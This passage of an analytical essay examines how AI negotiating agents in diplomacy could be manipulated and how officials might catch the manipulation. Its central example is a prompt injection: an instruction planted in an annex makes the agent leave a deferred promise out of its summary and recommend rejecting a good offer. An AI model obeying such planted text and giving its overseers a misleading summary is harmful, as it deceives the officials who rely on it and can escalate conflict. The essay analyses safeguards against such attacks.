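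Officials also have less to fear from a bad refusal than from a bad agreement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An official may lose their career for approving a bad treaty but face no consequences for approving the refusal of a good offer.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

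A reviewer can rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject its advice despite good evidence that the advice is sound (algorithm aversion).

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. They did five practice rounds and then ten more. In most of those ten, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

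People with the least background in AI changed their answer 20 per cent of the time when the AI made a recommendation. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. These rates measure the AI's influence rather than how often it misled people, because they include changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

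Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer on the easier images, which participants could check for themselves. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of these cases and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, the public followed its advice about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent.

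Ignoring good advice was much more common. The public rejected correct advice in 45.1 per cent of all disagreements, and the cadets in 44.4 per cent. The cadets' training may have taught them to resist a machine's mistakes, but apparently not to recognise its correct advice.

This suggests that a trained official would usually resist bad advice when they can see the evidence against it. But the participants could see the aircraft, and an official reading a summary may not have the original offer. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system did not alert them, as when an official never hears about an offer of 60.

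Higher stakes seem to make people warier of AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real military targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. But wariness may not protect a negotiation in the same way. An officer who doubts a targeting system's recommendation to strike can hold fire. A cautious diplomat may feel that rejecting an offer is safest, which is also what an AI agent pushed into a hardline stance would recommend.

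People may also scrutinise an AI adviser less than an AI in charge. VCU Wilder School describes two large crisis simulations that Christopher Whyte ran with military and policy professionals. Participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when the AI had authority to decide, but behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis when it was only a tactical aid. Governments now use AI mainly as an adviser, so its presence alone may not make officials more cautious.

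### Experts advised by language models

None of those experiments tested an expert reviewing text from a language model. Some of the closest evidence comes from a medical simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained an error or a potentially harmful omission. The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the problem in each faulty draft, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

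In one case a child had signs of a dangerous complication of diabetes, but the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. Medical Economics reports that only five of the 20 doctors flagged the omission. The study was small, and the doctors may have been less careful because no real patient was at risk. But they were experts reviewing short messages in their own field.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced. An adversary could copy this sequence by leaving A's agent alone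 in the early rounds and interfering only when B makes a serious offer.

Other experts have underused good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The Australian Army Research Centre likewise concluded from realistic simulations that people may sometimes give no weight to an AI aid's data. An official who habitually ignores AI would not be swayed by a hardened agent, but would also ignore a sound one that recommended accepting 60.

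Making the AI explain its recommendations might help, but the evidence is mixed. Explanations reduced the Israeli personnel's aversion and led them to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. It also reports that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to check.

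### An offer with a missing clause

Suppose B sends A a letter with ten articles. In Article 2, B offers A 48 of the disputed 100 on signing. In Article 9, B promises another 12 after six months if independent monitors confirm the ceasefire has held. A third state has planted an instruction in an annex for A's agent to leave deferred promises out of its summaries. The agent reports that B is offering 48 on signing, which is below A's minimum of 50, and recommends rejection.

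With Article 9, the offer is worth 48 + 12p to A, where p is the chance that A receives the second part, so it is worth up to 60. This is more than the 50 that war is worth whenever p is above one in six, so A can prefer the offer to war without much trust in B.

Bismarck hardened the French in a similar way, by deleting words without adding any. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that an omission leaves nothing in a summary to inspect. A's officials could check every statement in the summary and find none that was false.

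The summary goes first to the desk officer who handles A's day-to-day relations with B. This officer has the best chance of noticing the omission, because B's letter is in the same file. But the officer may have dozens of other documents to deal with that day, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research showing that people skip independent checks more often under mental strain. The summary is fluent and its arithmetic is correct, so the officer has no particular reason to open the letter.

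The ambassador receives the summary with the desk officer's approval, perhaps without the letter attached. If B's negotiator mentioned a second transfer over dinner, the ambassador will wonder why the summary leaves it out. An ambassador who hasn't heard about the transfer would catch the omission only by reading the letter as a routine check.

The minister may receive only a one-line summary stating that B's latest offer falls below the minimum. If the minister asks whether B offered anything else, the answer will probably come from the same summary. Officials may also hesitate to reopen the question. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, advisers have reputations of their own, which can distort what they pass up or suppress. An ambassador known for toughness may not want to argue that B's offer was better than it looked.

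Three people have approved the refusal, but perhaps none of them has read the letter. If the desk officer has a one-in-four chance of noticing the omission, like the doctors reviewing the sick child's case, and the other two rely on the desk officer, the chance that anyone catches it is still one in four. If all three read the letter independently, each with the same chance of noticing, it rises to 58 per cent (1 − 0.75³).

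B might notice as well. Its negotiators know what they offered, so a reply that covered the 48 but not Article 9 would puzzle them. They would probably ask about it, which would ruin the third state's plan. They would not have this clue if they were told only that the offer was unacceptable. If B had planted the text itself, it would have no reason to mention Article 9 again.

A could also have a second model check the summary, but models are poor at noticing what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI reviewers on pairs of medical notes that were identical except for an error in one of them. The reviewers scored the faulty note lower 79 to 94 per cent of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when it was a missing fact, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

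The reviewers did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, two versions of this method caught only 25 and 37 per cent of the notes with omissions. A diplomatic letter with numbered articles should be easier to review, because software can check whether the summary covers each article in turn. Software that did this here would have a good chance of finding that Article 9 was missing.

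### Safeguards from diplomatic practice

The simplest safeguard is for someone to read B's letter. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) advises policymakers to check a model's output against original sources and to remain able to do the work without it. Reading the letter takes some of the time the AI was meant to save and requires staff who can read B's language. A ministry could reduce the extra work by having officials read every offer in full while the AI summarises the annexes. The planted instruction would still reach the agent, but the officials would see Article 9 themselves.

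A written mandate that only people can change would stop an intruder from raising A's minimum. It would not have helped with B's letter, because the agent compared an incomplete offer with the correct minimum. It would also slow A down if B unexpectedly proposed a prisoner exchange, because the agent would have to wait for new instructions and the chance might pass. The mandate would be more useful if it also required a person to make the final decision on any offer above, say, 40. An apparent offer of 48 would then reach someone who could ask to see the letter.

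A could also require that every offer its agent refuses be reported to an official with the authority to accept it. Ordinary software should copy B's words into the report, because an agent describing the letter would again report an offer of 48. The official would have a lot to read, since two agents can exchange hundreds of proposals overnight, and B could bury a good offer among trivial ones. Reporting only the best offers would reduce the reading, but the agent must not rank them.

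With a separate human channel, A's ambassador can ask B's ambassador what the offer includes. Siddiqui recalls face-to-face conversations in Britain that revealed a political undercurrent missing from the data and helped American diplomats warn Washington about Brexit. A similar conversation could bring up Article 9. The channel would be less reliable if B were the saboteur, since B's ambassador could avoid the subject. It would also make it harder for A to commit itself through an inflexible agent, because B would know that A's ambassador could overrule the agent.

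A second analysis helps only if it is independent of the first. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared suppliers and model families could cause the same failure in several ministries and their allies. A second copy of A's model would probably follow the same planted text, and a false annex could mislead a different model too. The second analyst should therefore use another supplier's model, or none, and should not see the first summary.

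False alarms add to the work of checking. The more sensitive of Fox and colleagues' two methods wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of sound notes. At that rate, officials would needlessly reread about 12 originals for every 200 accurate summaries. They might then start to dismiss the warnings, as the cadets often dismissed correct advice.

Finally, A can rehearse the talks with officials playing a hostile B. The organisers could plant instructions in annexes to test the agent, and slip an incomplete summary into the desk officer's ordinary work to test the people. This takes experienced staff away from other duties, reveals the mandate to more of them, and covers only the tricks the organisers think of. Easy rehearsals could also do harm by leading officials to rely too much on the agent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people over-relied more on automation that was always highly accurate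 than on automation whose accuracy varied.

If a ministry could adopt only two of these measures, it should probably read every offer in full and report refusals in the other side's own words. Both let a person see B's actual offer, no matter which outsider tampered with the agent or how.

### Twelve papers among 79,954

No published experiment appears to have tested whether these safeguards would catch a hardened agent. Pozniak and Sania, of Harvard's Belfer Center, searched for research that evaluates AI in foreign policy. They screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 by keyword, had a language model classify 1,370 of them, and checked the closest matches by hand. As a check on the keywords, they included 500 records that the first screen had rejected, and found no relevant paper among them.

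Twelve papers qualified, about 0.015 per cent of the total. Seven used games as a stand-in for foreign policy, and six of those seven used Diplomacy. The other five dealt with real-world subjects, such as escalation, territorial disputes and the safety of military decision aids.

The true number is probably somewhat higher, because Pozniak and Sania searched only titles and abstracts and could not see classified work. Their list also leaves out CSIS's first benchmark of foreign policy decisions, which they cite elsewhere. They excluded the MIT negotiation competition because it did not involve states.

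A few more papers of the same kind would still not show whether diplomats correct an AI's advice. For example, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), one of the five, had 107 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared their decisions with those of simulated players run by language models. It measured how the experts and models differed but did not test whether the experts would have caught a model's mistake.

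The missing experiment would give working diplomats an AI summary of B's letter that omits Article 9, and count how many still recommended rejection. Some would also receive the letter, some only the summary, and others an accurate summary for comparison. Another version would omit a harsh clause and recommend acceptance, to test whether reviewers catch softening more often than hardening. Pozniak and Sania recommend comparing people alone, models alone and the two together, which would also show whether human review improves on the agent's judgement.

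### The case for using AI anyway

Some supporters of AI in diplomacy think its benefits outweigh such risks. According to fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, a Belfer Center report predicts that AI will soon be able to do most of a diplomat's job, including negotiation and crisis response, and presents this as a great opportunity. Siddiqui is more cautious, but expects careful adoption to extend diplomats' reach and speed up their analysis.

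People leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two sets of notes, missing facts were the most common kind. A tired delegation could overlook Article 9 in a long draft, and an AI that reads every page might find it. Elbaum and Panter list the ability to take in more material, faster, as one of these models' strengths. But a tired delegation is as likely to miss a harsh clause as a generous one, whereas an adversary can choose which clause the AI leaves out.

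Benjamin Jensen of CSIS thinks better training can correct models' strange answers, and that they need to learn the language of foreign policy from treaties and diplomatic cables. In an interview carried by Michigan Public, an American radio station, he described an AI that, when asked about the Arctic, speculated about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Such training should reduce these errors, but any diplomat would have caught this one. A well-written summary that omits one article is much harder to catch, and better training might make it more convincing.

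The fp21 article questions whether putting a person in the loop is enough, and cautions against using AI for any task whose results the user cannot check. It cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which people working with AI did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. They did better than the average person and were good at creating content, but they were very poor at making decisions, which is what diplomats do when they review an AI's recommendation to reject an offer.

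The Belfer report also predicts that AI could reduce foreign ministries' staff to a bare minimum within 15 to 20 years. A ministry that made these cuts would have fewer desk officers to open B's letter, and eventually fewer ambassadors with experience as desk officers.

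## How a manipulated hard line could worsen a crisis

Suppose nobody in A's foreign ministry opens B's letter, and A's agent refuses the offer of 60. No military action has been taken yet. The refusal makes the crisis more dangerous only if B takes it as a sign of A's intentions and responds with something worse than another offer, and A's leaders then find it hard to back down.

### How B interprets the refusal

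Representatives who disobeyed instructions have misled governments before. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis describes how Washington and Berlin tried to settle a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s while their agents there behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's provocations were official policy, so both became more suspicious.

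B would face the same problem, because it would see A's refusal but not the mandate its agent had departed from. Jervis thinks officials generally see other governments as more united and disciplined than those governments are, and tend to mistake a foreign ministry's view for the whole government's. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was prepared to act in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly to a foreign minister whose view few other Japanese leaders shared. If A negotiated mainly through an AI agent, B might likewise mistake the agent's position for A's.

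Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, writes that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually conclude that they misjudged its motives rather than its situation. He believes governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, but he bases this on historical examples rather than a count. He warns that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so they know little about how often governments on good terms judge each other correctly.

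B's reaction should also depend on how reliable it thinks AI agents are. Suppose B sees a 20 per cent chance that A wants war, and expects a warlike A to refuse 60 nine times in ten and a peaceful A to refuse it once in ten. After a refusal, B should raise that chance to 69 per cent (0.18/0.26). If B knows that a peaceful A's agent would refuse four times in ten, the chance rises only to 36 per cent (0.18/0.50). Public knowledge that AI negotiators malfunction would therefore make a refusal less alarming.

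### From a refusal to a confrontation

B might treat the refusal as ordinary bargaining and offer 65. An agent stuck at 75 would refuse that too, but a second failed offer need not bring war closer. The danger grows if B moves troops to the border instead. A's ministers, who think they have been reasonable, may then see the move as unprovoked. Jervis gives the example of Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who saw no danger that China would enter the Korean War to defend itself because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders blamed China's constant hostility.

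If A answers B's troops with its own, each side has more reason to believe the other is hostile. In Jervis's spiral model, two states overestimate each other's hostility even though they could bridge their differences. A manipulated hard line could start such a spiral because, by definition, the agent has refused a deal that both governments prefer to no deal.

Tension can also rise because two states have a real conflict, not because they misunderstand each other. The United States and Japan took increasingly hostile steps against each other during the 1930s, leading to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis argues that these steps mostly revealed a real conflict, because Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China. If two states using AI negotiators were in that position, an agent that had not been manipulated would not have prevented war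 either.

A crisis can also change what leaders will risk. Drawing on psychological research, Jervis explains that most people would take a certain $10 over a 20 per cent chance of $55. But they would rather run a 20 per cent risk of losing $55 than lose $10 for certain, although the gamble costs them $11 on average. If B seized a border town after the refusal, A's ministers might take a similarly poor gamble to recover it, a decision they would not have faced if A had accepted 60 a week earlier.

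### Leaders who have taken a public position

Leaders may find it harder to retreat once they have committed themselves in public. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a contest in which leaders repeatedly choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs "audience costs", which grow as the public confrontation continues. These costs can help prevent war, because a leader who risks them shows resolve. But if both leaders become locked in before either knows how determined the other is, they may fight over something that neither originally thought worth a war.

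In the example of A and B, suppose A's ministers defend their agent by promising never to accept less than 75, and B's leaders respond by promising never to let A have more than 50. A's leaders would lose the equivalent of 12 points by breaking their promise, and B's leaders would lose 9. A now needs at least 62 to prefer a deal to war, while B will allow A at most 61. Together, the two promises have closed a zone of agreement that was 20 points wide, although neither would have closed it alone.

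An agent's private refusal creates audience costs only if someone publishes it and A's leaders endorse it instead of saying that they are still studying the offer.

Even then, the costs may be small. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to escape from them, and the public cared more about the policy itself than about whether a leader's actions matched earlier words. During the Iran hostage crisis, for example, Americans punished President Carter for his handling of it, but Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that he had failed to carry out his threats. (The polls did not ask that precise question.)

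Experiments partly support Fearon's theory. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* reports that Michael Tomz's 2007 experiments found higher audience costs when a country backed down after fighting had begun. The experiments gave no evidence that a president could raise these costs beforehand, as Fearon's model requires. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) describes continuing disputes over whether audience costs exist and how to measure them.

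Leaders can still become trapped without audience costs if they and the public share a false belief. In 1959 Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his government's uncompromising correspondence with China about their disputed border. Some historians think the anger this caused later prevented him from compromising. Snyder and Borghard argue that Nehru wanted a hard line anyway, and that Indians opposed concessions because they thought China was an aggressor and India would win. The public had learned about the military balance from the same governing elite that had misjudged it. In October 1962 China attacked and drove Indian forces out of the disputed territory.

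A false annex about B's troop strength could have a similar effect. If A's agent believed it and convinced ministers, who then told the public that B was exhausted, voters would oppose 60 on its merits. Exposing the annex as false might not change their minds quickly.

### Two messages from Khrushchev

The Cuban Missile Crisis offers a way to examine these steps together. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. On 26 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, privately proposed to withdraw them in return for an American promise not to invade the island. The next day, he publicly added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

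The second message set harder terms without taking a harsher tone. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) began by praising Kennedy for a "reasonable step" to keep their ships apart. He may not have realised how difficult the public demand would be for Kennedy. Snyder and Borghard quote Khrushchev's foreign policy assistant, Oleg Troyanovsky, as saying that nobody had thought of this.

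In the popular version of what happened next, Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, cleverly suggested accepting Friday's offer and ignoring Saturday's. People called this the "Trollope ploy", after a plot device in Anthony Trollope's novels in which a woman treats a casual romantic gesture as a marriage proposal.

The historian Sheldon Stern, who studied the White House tapes, calls this a myth in History News Network's *The Trollope Ploy Myth Lives On*. Kennedy insisted to his advisers that they could not ignore a public offer. He said that the missiles in Turkey were not militarily useful and that to any rational person the exchange would "look like a very fair trade". Almost all the advisers disagreed. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wanted to stick to Friday's terms and warned that a trade would alarm America's allies. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary,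 wanted to reject the trade publicly and keep up the pressure.

Kennedy eventually agreed to try Friday's terms first, largely to placate his advisers, but predicted that Khrushchev would return to the missiles in Turkey. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he added to the draft reply an offer to discuss the public Soviet proposals. The reply, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), went out at 8.05 that evening, and the White House released it to the press.

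That evening Robert Kennedy also met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and promised that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey after the crisis if the Soviets kept the promise secret. The president had a backup plan to have the head of the United Nations propose the trade, so that he could accept it from a neutral party. He didn't need it, because Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

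Thompson and Thompson, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, point out that many important meetings were not taped. They use a later interview with Kennedy's speechwriter to credit Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador, with the idea of answering the first letter. This affects who deserves credit for the reply, but not the evidence that Kennedy also made a secret concession.

#### What a steered agent might have recommended

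If Kennedy had used an AI agent and an outsider had steered it to consider only Saturday's message, its recommendation would have depended on its mandate. If Bundy and McNamara had written the mandate, the agent would probably have advised Kennedy to reject the trade and prepare an attack. This would have been a hardline stance, because Kennedy preferred the trade to war. The agent might have recommended accepting the trade if its mandate had reflected Kennedy's own view of the missiles in Turkey.

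Hiding the conciliatory letter would therefore not have guaranteed a hard line. It would have removed evidence that Khrushchev wanted a way out, but it would also have removed a grievance. McNamara was angry that Khrushchev had changed his terms before the Americans could reply, and an agent that saw only Saturday's terms would not have known they had changed.

Steering the agent to consider only Friday's letter could have been just as dangerous. The agent might then have held out for a settlement that did not involve Turkey. Bundy wanted roughly that, but Kennedy thought Khrushchev would refuse it. An adversary can harden an agent's position by hiding a bad offer as well as a good one, if the bad offer is the only one still available.

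People could have overruled such an agent at several points. Kennedy and his advisers had both messages, so any of them could have asked why the agent discussed only one. When Secretary of State Dean Rusk proposed a reply that put off the question of Turkey, Kennedy asked whether it amounted to a rejection. He could have asked the same about an agent's draft. His brother's meeting with Dobrynin also let him make an offer that the official reply left out.

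Kennedy also reserved the decision to use force for himself. After a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba that Saturday, McNamara urged him to destroy the launch site at dawn. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that Kennedy approved calling up 14,000 air reservists but put off the strikes. He would order them if the Soviets fired on American planes the next day, once he knew the results of the UN's talks with Moscow.

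These checks worked partly because Kennedy was more willing to compromise than almost all of his advisers. A president who usually followed the majority might have needed little encouragement from an AI to refuse a compromise.

### When both sides use AI agents

Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged ten letters during the Cuban missile crisis, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). A messenger delivered Khrushchev's Friday letter to the American embassy at 4.43 p.m. Moscow time, according to the State Department's text, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). The White House received it more than 11 hours later, at 9.15 p.m. Washington time. Two AI agents could exchange ten letters in a few minutes.

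Faster exchanges could help A and B find a deal before their armies move. But the agents could also refuse each other's offers dozens of times before an official read the first one. If each agent took the other's refusals as evidence of bad faith, both might soon advise their governments that talks were hopeless. The governments could prevent this by agreeing to pause for several hours after every refusal, though pausing would also delay an urgent ceasefire.

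If agents did most of the talking, diplomats would have fewer reasons to meet. At a private meeting, Robert Kennedy could make Dobrynin a promise that the president was unwilling to put in a public letter. An agent could also send a secret offer, but B might hesitate to rely on it without hearing from someone close to A's leader, especially if B suspected that a third state had tampered with the agent.

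Using similar models on both sides could also make mistakes coincide. Suppose each agent has a 10 per cent chance of misreading a mediator's conciliatory proposal as an ultimatum. Both will misread it 1 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they run on the same model and always make the same mistake. In the second case, neither agent would correct the other, and a third state would need only one planted document to mislead both governments. But agents running on the same model might understand each other better, so using similar models could either raise or lower the overall risk.

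### Do people give in to a machine's threat?

B might respond to an inflexible machine by giving in. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested a far more extreme form of automation, in which a computer can launch nuclear weapons. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

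All participants first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Participants estimated the chance of nuclear use and said whether Britain should cross the line anyway.

In the first study, with 800 members of the public, automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed crossing the line was 20 per cent with automation and 10.9 per cent without it. The second study, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

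The third study surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who read both explicit threats in random order:

| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

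The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable than the one Putin controlled, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine nobody could bargain with, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from it.

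If B reacted the same way to A's agent, it might raise its offer, and the tampering would backfire. However, participants in the experiment knew that Russia had automated its threat, because the scenario stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. B would have no such notice that A's agent had been manipulated. The experiment also measured reactions to a threat of nuclear attack, and B might find it much easier to ignore an agent that only turned down an offer.

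Giving in may also cause problems later. In the first study, explicit nuclear threats made people see Russia as more threatening and increased support for military spending. Automation did not significantly add to either effect. B might similarly sign the deal and then start to rearm.

### Why a refusal may do little harm

Many refusals do not worsen a crisis. After A's agent turns down an offer of 60, A's army is where it was before, and B can make the same offer next week. Jervis argues that when both sides would prefer any settlement to war, either can still avoid war by backing down at the last minute, as long as it is still free to do so.

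Leaders also decide separately whether to use force. Even the Soviet Union's semi-automatic nuclear system, known as Dead Hand, left the final decision to an officer in a bunker, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. In the AI simulations that RUSI describes, nuclear weapons tended to be used when one side was about to lose a conventional war. After a failed negotiation, it would take several more decisions to reach that point.

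These are good reasons to doubt that one refusal would cause a war, but they are less reassuring when time is short. If A's army will run out of ammunition on Friday, or B's government will fall on Sunday, the offer may lapse before A finds the fault. People may also keep dying while the talks are suspended, even if the war doesn't spread.

### Blaming the machine

Using an AI agent could make it easier for leaders to back down, because they could blame the hard line on a compromised AI. Snyder and Borghard list other excuses that leaders have used to save face, such as deferring to a neutral party or claiming that the other side conceded something elsewhere.

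In the earlier example, A's leaders would lose the equivalent of 12 points by breaking their promise, so they needed at least 62. If the excuse reduced that loss to 3, they could accept 53 or more. A deal would then be possible again, because B could still let A have up to 61. The excuse would be less convincing if A's ministers had recently praised the agent's firmness. A's leaders would also have to admit that they had let an outsider interfere with their diplomacy, and some governments might prefer to make a secret concession, as Kennedy did. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, his administration's silence about Turkey lasted more than 25 years.

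If A blames B for tampering that a third state carried out, B will face a false accusation of sabotage on top of the refusal of its offer. A could avoid this by reporting a malfunction and accepting the offer before it looks for the culprit.

A government that had hardened its agent on purpose could also blame a hacker. In the earlier example, sending an agent fixed at 68 made sense for A only if B was more than about 56 per cent likely to accept, because failure meant war. If A can blame a hacker and still take 60, it loses almost nothing when B refuses, so even a small chance of getting 68 makes the bluff worthwhile. A could also refuse every offer for months while its army gained ground, then claim that the agent had been tampered with when its allies began to complain.

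Once B expected this, it would refuse 68 and wait for A to disown its agent. That would stop the bluff from working, but B might also wait when A's government really meant its demand, which could lead to war. B would also be less likely to believe an honest government when someone had in fact manipulated its agent.

A could make an honest claim more believable by giving a mediator a sealed copy of its mandate before the talks. If the agent refused 60, the mediator could open the copy and confirm that the mandate allowed a deal at 60, without telling B how much less A would have accepted. The copy wouldn't prove the claim, because A could deposit a moderate mandate and secretly give its agent a harsher one. B would learn more from what A did next, because a government that had wanted the deal all along should be willing to accept the offer its agent refused and give up any ground it had taken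 since.
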